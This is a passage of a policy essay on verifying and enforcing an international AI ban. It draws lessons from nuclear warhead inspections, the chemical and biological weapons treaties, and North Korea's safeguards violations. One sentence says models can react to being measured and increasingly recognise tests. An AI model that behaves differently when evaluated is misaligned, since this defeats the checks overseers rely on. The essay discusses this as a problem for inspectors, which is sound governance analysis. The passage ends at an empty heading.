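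The first version of the device recognised cobalt-60, a stand-in for plutonium. In 2012, the team measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and the device was eventually able to tell whether the proportion of plutonium-239 was high enough for weapons. The engineers wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code close to the machine's own instructions, to see which a suspicious partner could check more easily. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by Norway and the United Kingdom, says they never discussed or used information that could help someone build a bomb. It also calls the device a research tool and warns that using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

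### Torland and Luvania

The two countries also rehearsed inspections, using an imaginary weapon state called Torland and an imaginary state without weapons called Luvania. In 2008 and 2009 they swapped roles, so British experts played the Luvanian inspectors at a mock weapon laboratory in Norway. The inspectors could follow a dummy bomb through its dismantling with high confidence. They marked the seals with random patterns of glitter so that nobody could swap one unnoticed, though some seals peeled off the painted walls. But none of their measures could confirm that the object was the declared type of bomb to begin with, which the participants call the initialisation problem. The inspectors were limited by what they were allowed to measure, even though they came from a country that builds warheads.

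Norway inspected a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. The Norwegian team had experience of chemical weapons inspections, nuclear safeguards or the earlier exercises. This time the organisers told the hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. The hosts refused to provide maps and insisted on operating all the equipment, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* (2012). They let in four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes, much of which the inspectors spent changing into protective clothing.

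The Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the building and could not tell how someone might smuggle material out of it. They also could not judge the seals on the container, because the hosts would not say how it was built. A more cooperative host could have told them what they needed to know about the building and the container without revealing anything about bombs. The comparison with 2009 is imperfect because the inspectors had changed as well as the hosts. Britain still valued having partners without weapons, and reported that the Norwegians had challenged some of its long-standing opinions.

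### Proving a match without showing the object

An information barrier still measures the secret, so both sides have to trust the electronics that hide it. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposed never recording the secret. They presented the idea in 2012, and Nature published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* in 2014. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

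In their example, Alice has two bags of 7 marbles each and wants to convince Bob that both bags hold the same number, without telling him what the number is.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. In both buckets of a pair, she puts the same large random number of marbles, for example 412.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
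4. Bob counts 419 marbles in both. He now has good reason to think that the bags match, but because he never saw the 412, he cannot work out the 7.

If one bag held only 5 marbles, Alice would need a rigged pair with 412 in one bucket and 414 in the other. She would avoid detection only if Bob left that pair unopened, a chance of one in ten. If they repeated the procedure, her chance of avoiding detection both times would fall to one in a hundred.

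A warhead inspection uses neutrons instead of marbles. The inspectors already trust one warhead, the reference, and want to know whether another object is identical to it. A neutron beam passes through the object to a row of detectors. Fewer neutrons arrive where the material is denser, which creates a pattern the owner wants to keep secret. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads each detector with as many counts as the reference warhead would block. If the object matches the reference, each detector in this invented example should end up at 1,000.

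| Detector | Loaded beforehand | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,150 |
| C | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, its square root, so the extra 150 at detector B stands out. With a real warhead, the inspectors see the same 1,000 at every detector as they would with nothing in the beam, so they learn nothing about the design.

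The owner could cheat by loading detector B with 250 counts to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the reference and which on the other object. If one set suits the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will pair it with the real warhead and see a mismatch. After five rounds, a cheating owner would have about a 3% chance of escaping detection, provided that the test always reveals a mismatch.

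Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with blocks of aluminium and steel hidden under a cover. Their detectors contain a liquid in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. The matching object gave the flat result they expected. They easily detected fakes made by swapping the two sides, adding a steel cube or removing one. The result was less clear when they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, because chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 77 tests. They suggested stricter criteria or more measurements for such cases.

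They also worked out the odds for larger inspections. If there are *n* objects including the reference, all the others are fakes, and a mismatch goes unnoticed with probability *β*, the chance of escaping one round is at most:

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

With ten objects and a *β* of 10%, that is 19%. The formula assumes that every important kind of fake would show up at some beam energy and angle. People who know how weapons work are best placed to judge whether this is true, but they can do so while designing the method and need not attend each inspection.

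Scientists at Sandia reviewed the proposal in Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and objected mainly that the method shows only that the objects are alike, so they might all be empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a warhead they already trust for comparison. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests visiting a missile base unannounced and picking a weapon at random, since a weapon on active duty is presumably real. Both sides would then have to guard it between inspections.

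The Sandia reviewers also warned that a failed test can leak secrets. If the neutron source did not switch on, for example, the detectors would show only what the owner had loaded, a negative image of the warhead. Each measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors could not repeat it as freely as a computer repeats a calculation. But the reviewers liked letting inspectors choose at the last minute, and pointed out that this would work with other kinds of detector too.

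### What carries over to AI

In both nuclear cases, physics determines the signal, so it doesn't change over time. A 500-tonne explosion will shake the ground as hard in 2050 as it does now, and plutonium-239 always emits the same gamma rays. This is partly true of AI chips, since inspectors can measure their power use and estimate how many operations they perform. But as algorithms improve, a physical check could confirm that an operator had stayed within a compute limit, but not that the limit was still low enough. The power and traffic patterns that distinguish training a model from running it also change as methods change, so inspectors would have to recalibrate their instruments, as seismologists did for Kazakh rock.

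Recalibration requires data from real training runs of known size. An inspectorate could record companies' runs, much as Swedish seismologists recorded other countries' bomb tests. A halt would end the supply of data from frontier runs, so governments would be wise to collect it beforehand. Smaller runs that remain legal could fill some of the gaps later.

An agreed reference is easier to get for a declared training run than for a warhead, where inspectors would need a genuine example from a missile base. In re-execution, inspectors rerun part of the training and compare the result with the operator's own record. They choose which part to rerun only after the operator has committed to that record.

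Joint work on methods has barely begun for AI. Britain and Norway took eight years to produce a research tool that checks one property of plutonium. Britain and the United States worked on warhead monitoring from 2000 to 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting early with an incomplete system for AI, with powers that governments can quickly extend. The work needs engineers from rival states who can take each other's devices apart, and chips to test the devices on, but not a jointly built frontier model.

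The abilities of a model are much harder to check this way. No known physical measurement of the chips that run a model shows whether it could help design a weapon. Comparing it with a reference model would not help much either, because a harmless new model and a very dangerous one would both fail to match. Unlike warheads, models can also react to being measured, and they increasingly recognise tests. The methods have little time to mature, too. The Group of Scientific Experts spent twenty years on a signal that did not change, but models can outgrow a capability test almost as soon as testers have built it, as UK AISI found with its hardest cyber range.

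A ban could avoid part of the problem by allowing only models on an approved list. Inspectors would then only need to identify the running model, which they could do by comparing hashes of the weights. But somebody would first have to decide which models were safe enough to list, which is the initialisation problem again. Inspectors can trust that a warhead from a missile base is real because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Years of wide use without a disaster might count as similar evidence for an older model, but a new model has no such history.

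## What happens when a violator invents something the inspectors have never seen?

Inspectors usually learn about a new weapon late, from someone who worked on it. This happened with a group of Soviet nerve agents and with the Soviet Union's biological weapons. In both cases, scientists outside the secret programme could recognise a good deal once they had a sample or could enter a building, but for years they lacked access, data they could check, or governments willing to act. An international weapons laboratory would have supplied little of this. Still, both cases show how much inspectors depend on people who study banned weapons to defend against them.

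### A list and a wider ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. States declare their weapons, weapon plants and certain industrial sites, and inspectors visit them. A state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state cannot refuse it. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority.

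Routine checks rely on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic substances known to have been developed or used as weapons, and the main ingredients for the last step in making them. The ban is much wider than these lists. Under the general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and amount that fit that purpose. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the day someone makes it, even if it is not on any schedule.

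The general-purpose criterion makes the ban cover new inventions, but inspectors still have to find them. They can compare a declaration with a list much more easily than they can judge an owner's intentions. An AI treaty would face the same choice. A FLOP threshold works like a list, while the CIGI proposal's ban on systems of unacceptable risk works like the general-purpose criterion.

Even using a list can take expertise, because some entries describe families of molecules with an unlimited number of members. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, points out that a chemist can usually tell whether a substance belongs to a listed family, but that many officials who apply the rules are not chemists. Software could help them, though states would first have to agree on how to test and approve it.

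### Thirty laboratories that take exams

The OPCW sends samples for independent analysis to designated laboratories, which its member states run. In May 2025 there were 30 such laboratories in 25 countries, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that any laboratory in a member state can apply, and that the organisation keeps secret which laboratories work on which case.

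A laboratory must pass regular tests to keep its status. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes one in which chemists had 15 days to look for suspected weapon compounds in six samples. The OPCW (2023) normally requires a laboratory to take at least one test a year, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. A laboratory that fails can lose its designation and may not analyse real samples in the meantime. The OPCW also pairs less experienced laboratories with stronger ones so that their staff can train together.

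This arrangement partly answers the 1946 worry about recruitment. Wasil and colleagues suspect that an international AI body would need more than a "policing" role to attract technical talent. The OPCW can use chemists who keep their research jobs at home and analyse samples on request. The exams also let governments check a laboratory's competence without relying on its reputation. An AI inspectorate could test its evaluators similarly, by giving them models in which the organisers had hidden a particular ability.

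### Making a little of what is banned

Chemists need samples of a poison to develop detectors, protective clothing and treatments for it. The convention therefore lets states make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Each state may run one small-scale facility. It may also have one other approved facility that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others that make up to 10 kg a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for these civilian purposes does not have to declare it. This exemption does not cover protective work, presumably because a state could easily use such work to hide a weapon programme.

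This is a precedent for limited development in support of a ban. States do the work in their own laboratories, and the OPCW inspects the declared facilities. The equivalent for AI would be to let governments train a few otherwise forbidden models to study how to detect and defend against them.

The allowance would be riskier for AI, however. A few grams of a chemical have the same properties as a tonne, so researchers can learn most of what they need from a small sample. A small AI model often lacks the abilities of a large one, so researchers studying frontier AI might need a full frontier model. A thief could also make unlimited copies of a stolen model's weights, which isn't possible with a stolen gram of a chemical. Limits on quantity make protective research fairly safe in chemistry, but secure storage would matter far more for AI.

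### Nine years from first review to listing

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the common name for a group of nerve agents that seem to have come from a secret Soviet programme. Much of the public information about them comes from former members of the programme, particularly the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*. Outsiders had heard of the agents before the OPCW existed, since the publications Kelle cites on them go back to 1995, two years before the convention took effect.

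The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011 but could not confirm what they were, and the agents stayed off the list. Publications gave conflicting descriptions, and no independent evidence showed which descriptions were right.

On 4 March 2018, a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England. Eight days later, the prime minister announced that Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down had identified a Novichok agent. Britain asked the OPCW to check. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and several designated laboratories independently found the same substance. The OPCW's public summary, released on 12 April, confirmed the match but did not use the word "Novichok". Within six weeks of the attack, scientists in several countries had identified a weapon that was on none of the treaty's lists. At the end of June, a second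 poisoning with the same substance, in nearby Amesbury, killed one person.

Changing the list took much longer. In April, Russia suggested that the OPCW's director-general draft an amendment, but only a member state can formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed one in October. The council approved it in January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's mission had called the proposal politically motivated, and in April Russia formally objected. Russia also had a rival proposal, but the OPCW's staff judged that one part of it did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia eventually dropped that part, and the member states adopted both proposals in November 2019. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records their decision on the joint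 proposal.

The new entries took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and nine years after the board's first review. The OPCW (2020) explained which facilities states now had to declare. It also added measurements of some of the new agents to its reference database, which helps designated laboratories recognise them. Kelle infers from these additions that the new duties affected some member states, though it is unclear how many.

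The new list was soon out of date. In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed ones but was not on the list. The OPCW could still report what kind of substance it was, but finding out who was responsible was harder. Russia proposed an OPCW visit and a team was ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states put four formal questions to Russia, which sent back a long set of documents without answering them. When Kelle wrote in 2022, those states had not requested a challenge inspection.

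An international weapon laboratory might have helped in 2011 by making the substances described in the publications and giving the board reliable data. But the convention already allowed national laboratories to do this work, and any member state could have proposed a new entry. Porton Down's quick identification suggests that at least one of these laboratories was well prepared. A shared laboratory would have made it harder for one government to keep such knowledge to itself, but it could also have spread knowledge of a new weapon to all its members.

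### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Since 1987, members have been expected to report each year on matters such as their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks, but nobody has the job of checking them. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the treaty's support office had three full-time staff.

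Governments did try to add inspections. A group of experts began studying verification methods in 1991, but ten years later the United States rejected the resulting draft. An American ambassador objected that violators could still hide significant work in places they did not have to declare. Concern for companies' trade secrets also contributed.

The Soviet Union was breaking the treaty on a huge scale while serving as one of its three depositary states, which look after its formal documents. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a new programme, at about the time President Nixon ended the American one. They wanted to use genetic engineering, then very new, to create microbes better suited to war than natural ones. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally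 civilian organisation founded in 1973 that employed more than 50,000 people.

Biopreparat resembles what the 1946 consultants feared, a secret programme using new science to create new weapons. But Soviet biology lagged behind the West's, and Soviet scientists had persuaded the state to support genetic engineering partly by promising it weapons. Western biologists knew the basic techniques but not what Biopreparat was doing with them.

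### How experts came to believe the wrong story

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). When rumours of an accident reached the West that autumn, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city. Soviet officials blamed infected meat.

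The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He had good reasons to doubt the American explanation. The reports were mostly second-hand and did not mention a form of the disease that he thought the explanation required, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that later proved unfounded.

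Meselson questioned Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. Two years later he arranged for some of them to speak to more than 200 medical scientists and arms-control specialists in the United States. They showed autopsy photographs and gave daily counts of new patients. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". He also wanted further study, including interviews with survivors. American intelligence analysts remained unconvinced.

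The analysts were right. In February 1992, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told President Bush that an accident at the military site had caused the outbreak. Meselson was then able to take a team to the city twice. Autopsy slides showed that victims had breathed in the spores. The team also interviewed residents, mapped where the victims had been, and compared the map with weather records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which the team published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

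None of this required experience making weapons. Epidemiologists could probably have solved the case in 1979 if the Soviet authorities had let them in. The experts erred mainly because they had to rely on evidence selected by the people under suspicion. AI inspectors could make the same mistake just as easily if they see only the records a company chooses to show them.

But two details support the 1946 argument. Experts had struggled to explain why people kept falling ill for weeks after a single accident. Research from the 1950s had shown that the disease can take that long to appear, but investigators rediscovered that research only in the 1990s. Staff at a permanent laboratory might have remembered it, as the calutron veterans remembered a method that everyone else had dismissed.

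Experience with weapons also mattered in a dispute over the size of the release. Meselson's team estimated that it was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. William Patrick, who had spent more than 30 years on biological weapons research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, thought it must have been far larger. His view fits the account of a Soviet defector, Ken Alibek, who said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. This is a fair example of a weapon-maker noticing something other experts missed. Much of Patrick's experience came from an American programme that ended in 1969, but it was still useful more than two decades later.

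### What the defectors changed

On 6 October 1989, American scientists met Soviet colleagues in Moscow to discuss biological weapons control. The next day they visited a military medical institute in Leningrad, according to *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* (1989). Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in the same city, defected to Britain.

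By then, American and British intelligence had been collecting worrying information about Soviet biology for years. But according to Kelly (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get senior politicians' attention. David Kelly, a British microbiologist (not Kelley, the nuclear inspector), headed microbiology at Porton Down and took part in all the visits that followed.

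Moscow kept denying everything. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents from that time. In January 1990, the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information about Sverdlovsk and biological weapons. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials, and the foreign ministry backed down. Even Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, received a misleading account of the programme. In August, the foreign minister went to meet his American counterpart carrying a script that included the words "We have no biological weapons".

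British and American specialists first visited Soviet sites in January 1991. They chose four institutes because Pasechnik had known them well. The teams had at most 15 members, including interpreters, and little inspection experience, but they still noticed a lot. At one institute, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that chambers for testing how germs spread through the air were for agricultural projects. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming the rooms were under quarantine.

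In September 1992 the three governments agreed on more visits, which took place in October 1993 and January 1994. The specialists found large production plants in hardened buildings, space for equipment to fill weapons, and safety precautions much stricter than the current work required. People who worked on defence against biological weapons could see that such buildings did not fit their official purpose.

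But the visitors never found what Kelly calls a "smoking gun". Every site could also have served a peaceful purpose, so it was easier to gather evidence of past violations than to establish current activity. Their hosts restricted samples and documents, and later rules limited each visit to two days. The Russians also treated neighbouring organisations as separate sites, so the visitors had to give up a visit elsewhere to see one. The military laboratories stayed closed, and Zilinskas reported in 2016 that they still were.

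The visitors had to judge what they saw mostly by comparing it with intelligence, especially from defectors. Alibek, who had been deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in some of the visits on the Soviet side, defected in 1992. He confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors.

Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return, including two belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes that the industry's anger contributed to the United States rejecting the inspection plan in 2001. Frontier AI companies also have valuable secrets, and an early visit that alarmed them could make a later treaty harder to negotiate.

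By 1996 the process had collapsed. Kelly blames a lack of political will, Russia's failure to give a full account of its programme, and its refusal to open military sites. He thought follow-up visits needed a broader range of skills, so more expertise would have helped in places, but the visitors already knew enough to see through many of the false explanations. A shared biological weapons laboratory would not have given them access to the closed buildings, and if the Soviet Union had been a partner, its scientists could have learned the genetic engineering they were keen to acquire.

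Some of the visitors later inspected Iraq's biological programme for the United Nations in the 1990s. Key inspectors came from Britain, the United States and Russia, and Kelly was a senior adviser. He says their experience from the earlier visits was invaluable when Iraq resisted. Like the IAEA's inspectors, they became better at finding hidden programmes by looking for them.

### What an AI violator might do differently

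Novichok agents were related to nerve agents that chemists already knew, and Biopreparat used techniques from open science, so outsiders had a good starting point for understanding them. A secret AI project, however, might invent a training method that didn't closely resemble anything in the published literature. If inspectors obtained the code and needed a large training run to judge it, a national laboratory could do the run as well as an international one, provided it had an allowance like the one in the chemical treaty.

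Inspectors would still have to learn that the project existed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* includes whistleblowers among the few methods that work without the suspected country's permission. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees who might have talked, yet 16 years passed between its founding and Pasechnik's defection. A largely automated AI project might employ far fewer people and finish its work in months.

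## Would expertise help to enforce a ban once a violation is found?

Once inspectors have found a violation, more technical expertise is usually of limited help. It makes the finding harder to dispute, but governments decide whether to respond and control most of the means of doing so. The main exception would be a dangerous AI system that is already running, because stopping it might take another AI of similar ability.

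Enforcement has four steps: inspectors report what they have found, somebody rules that it breaks the agreement, governments decide how to respond, and somebody carries out the response. An inspectorate does the first step and often takes part in the second. According to the American Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), nuclear safeguards "only provide warning". *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the OPCW can suspend a member's privileges but relies largely on the UN Security Council and individual governments for anything harsher. When the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, Russia blocked tougher measures in the Council.

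### A declaration that did not match its waste

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted full inspections only in April 1992. It then declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, and said it had separated all of it from damaged reactor fuel in one operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how a few samples contradicted this account.

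Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle fresh plutonium, and also collected waste. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples. One test measured the plutonium's age. Plutonium-241 gradually turns into americium-241, and purifying the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. With a half-life of about 14.3 years for plutonium-241, the age is:

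years since separation ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

A sample with five atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 is about one year old, one with ten is about two years old, and one with sixteen is about three. A single operation should have left samples of roughly the same age, but the results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another test compared the mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste with the mix in the declared plutonium. The two should have matched if they came from the same fuel, but they didn't. Hans Blix, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

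The tests could not show how much plutonium North Korea had hidden. It might have been a few tens of grams from a small research reactor, or several kilograms from a larger one. Albright thought the total could be 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

The missing waste would have helped to settle the question, and it is hard to hide because each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of it. American satellite pictures showed two probable waste stores that North Korea had disguised. Inspectors had already visited one of them and seen an ordinary one-storey building. Older pictures showed a lower floor that builders had since buried, but the inspectors had not seen those pictures and had no equipment to detect a basement, and knowing how to build a bomb would not have helped them. When they asked to return, North Korea called the sites military and said the inspectors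 wanted to confirm what spies had found.

### From the finding to the first test

On 1 April 1993, less than eleven months after North Korea's false declaration, the IAEA's governing board ruled that the country was violating its safeguards agreement. The board reported the violation to the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) concludes from the later case of Iran that such referrals should happen without undue delay. North Korea was referred fairly quickly, but the Council did little in response.

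North Korea had already announced that it would leave the treaty. In May the Council voted 13–0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" it to comply (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons, but China's opposition limited the text to a request for inspections. In June, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

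A year later, North Korea unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could not record where each fuel rod had been. They had wanted to test a few hundred rods from known positions to learn whether the fuel was the original load. The United States sought sanctions, but China and Japan objected, and North Korea said that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the United States and North Korea reached a deal in October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors worth about $4 billion. Inspectors would monitor the freeze but would have to wait at least five years to visit the waste stores.

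Fischer writes that the United States in effect accepted not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, in exchange for stopping it from making more. This had some value, because North Korea had planned to finish a larger reactor in 1995 that could have made 40–50 kg of plutonium a year, and it was still incomplete in 2002. At full operation, the reactor would have produced roughly 300 kg over those seven years.

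The freeze ended and the oil deliveries stopped after Washington said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea began cutting the inspectors' seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In January it withdrew from the treaty with almost immediate effect. The Acronym Institute explains that North Korea argued it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993.

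That April, the Council expressed concern but did not condemn North Korea, because China and Russia feared that doing so would escalate the crisis, according to RFE/RL (2003). Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, said that "condemnations will not help", Voice of America reported. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the board's ruling. The Council was deadlocked again over new sanctions after the fourth test, in January 2016, according to Global Issues' *North Korea Momentarily Escapes Sanctions After Fourth Nuclear Test* (2016).

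Better measurements might have shown how urgent the danger was, but inspectors could not make them without access to the waste and the fuel rods. The governments that held back in 2003 objected to the likely consequences of acting, which no laboratory result could have changed. That spring, the United States invaded Iraq even though experienced IAEA inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. In both cases the agency's technical work was good, and governments did what they thought was in their interest.

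### Ruling on an AI violation

Rulings under an AI treaty might have to come within days. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten. But a violator with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in 28 hours, before the five days were up.

If the treaty's council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what Scher and colleagues call protective actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Any member may take protective action on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The acting state must publish its reasons and stop once the threat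 is gone.

This rule avoids the kind of deadlock that protected North Korea, but it also lets a government act on its own reading of the evidence. A trusted technical body could help other states judge whether that reading was right. This would be fairly simple if the accusation concerned an oversized training run, but harder if it concerned what a model could do or where a research project was heading. People who had trained frontier models would be most useful in the harder cases.

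The lab's experts could also help confirm that a violation had ended. Inspectors can see that a data centre has been destroyed, but not whether somebody copied the model's weights beforehand. An engineer who knew how such projects store their work could look for copies in the likely places, but could not prove that none remained.

### Who would hold the tools

Governments would control almost every tool that the AI proposals suggest.

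| Tool | Who would hold it | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips | Countries that host the main suppliers, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Keep a project from growing | Leaves the violator's existing chips in place |
| Access to supervised computing | Members with large monitored data centres | Reward countries for joining | Matters less to a country with plenty of chips |
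| Shutting down a site | The government of the country where it stands | Stop a company or private group | That government may be the violator |
| Economic sanctions | Individual governments, or the Security Council | Make defiance expensive | Slow, and permanent members can veto UN sanctions |
| Sabotage, seizure or force | National cyber agencies and armed forces | Stop an imminent danger | Could start a war, or hit the wrong target |

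A global lab could also offer members access to its own models and withdraw it from violators. This access might be a valuable reward, but countries with good models of their own would have less reason to care about losing it.

Cutting off chips looks more promising than the equivalent nuclear controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield suggests that countries' chip imports could be made conditional on safe regulation, and that national regulators could refuse large clusters to companies that reject oversight.

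The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling the supply chain could contain countries that stayed outside the agreement. It would deny those countries chips and chipmaking machines, ban imports of their AI services and forbid its members' citizens to help with their research. Members would get access to supervised computing for permitted uses, and poorer members would also get help with their costs. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a violator to hire.

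Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. But better algorithms could make the remaining chips more useful faster than the old ones failed. If a fraction *w* of the chips fails each year and algorithms become *g* times as efficient, the project's effective computing power changes each year by a factor of:

(1 − w) × g

If a tenth of the chips failed each year, an 11% annual improvement in algorithms would cancel out the loss. If algorithms improved at the historical rate of about threefold a year, effective computing power would grow 2.7-fold a year. An isolated project with few researchers would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry did, and the MIRI team thinks it would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. Still, a chip ban mainly provides time for other measures.

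The plan addresses exits like North Korea's by requiring a state that leaves to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could help it build superintelligence. The state would also remain subject to protective actions if it raced ahead afterwards. But a government determined to leave might refuse to cooperate, and the others would then have to decide whether to use force. The coalition would also have less power over its leaders, the United States and China, than over small countries. Both already have chips, and China is trying to build every part of the supply chain at home.

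### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French AI-safety organisation CeSIA, thinks a joint lab would address the wrong problem, because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Segerie mostly assumes this, but supports the resulting plan with examples of agreements reached before the technical details were settled. The European Union, for instance, passed its AI Act before it had defined every threshold.

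AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) similarly argues that if the United States and China both wanted a slowdown, they could verify it with existing methods by placing inspectors inside each other's AI companies. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their draft. But *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, Segerie's page of short posts, includes a report that France got the Security Council to take up the risk of losing control over AI as a question of world peace and security, which the Council had never done before.

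North Korea's history supports Segerie's view of what happens after a violation is found, but political will depends partly on evidence. In February 1993, the satellite pictures and sample results helped persuade the IAEA's board to demand access without a vote. Baker found that discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb led policymakers to strengthen nuclear inspections greatly. Clear proof that a model was dangerous might have a similar effect. Producing that proof takes expertise, but a national institute or an outside evaluator could supply it as easily as a global lab.

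### If the system is already running

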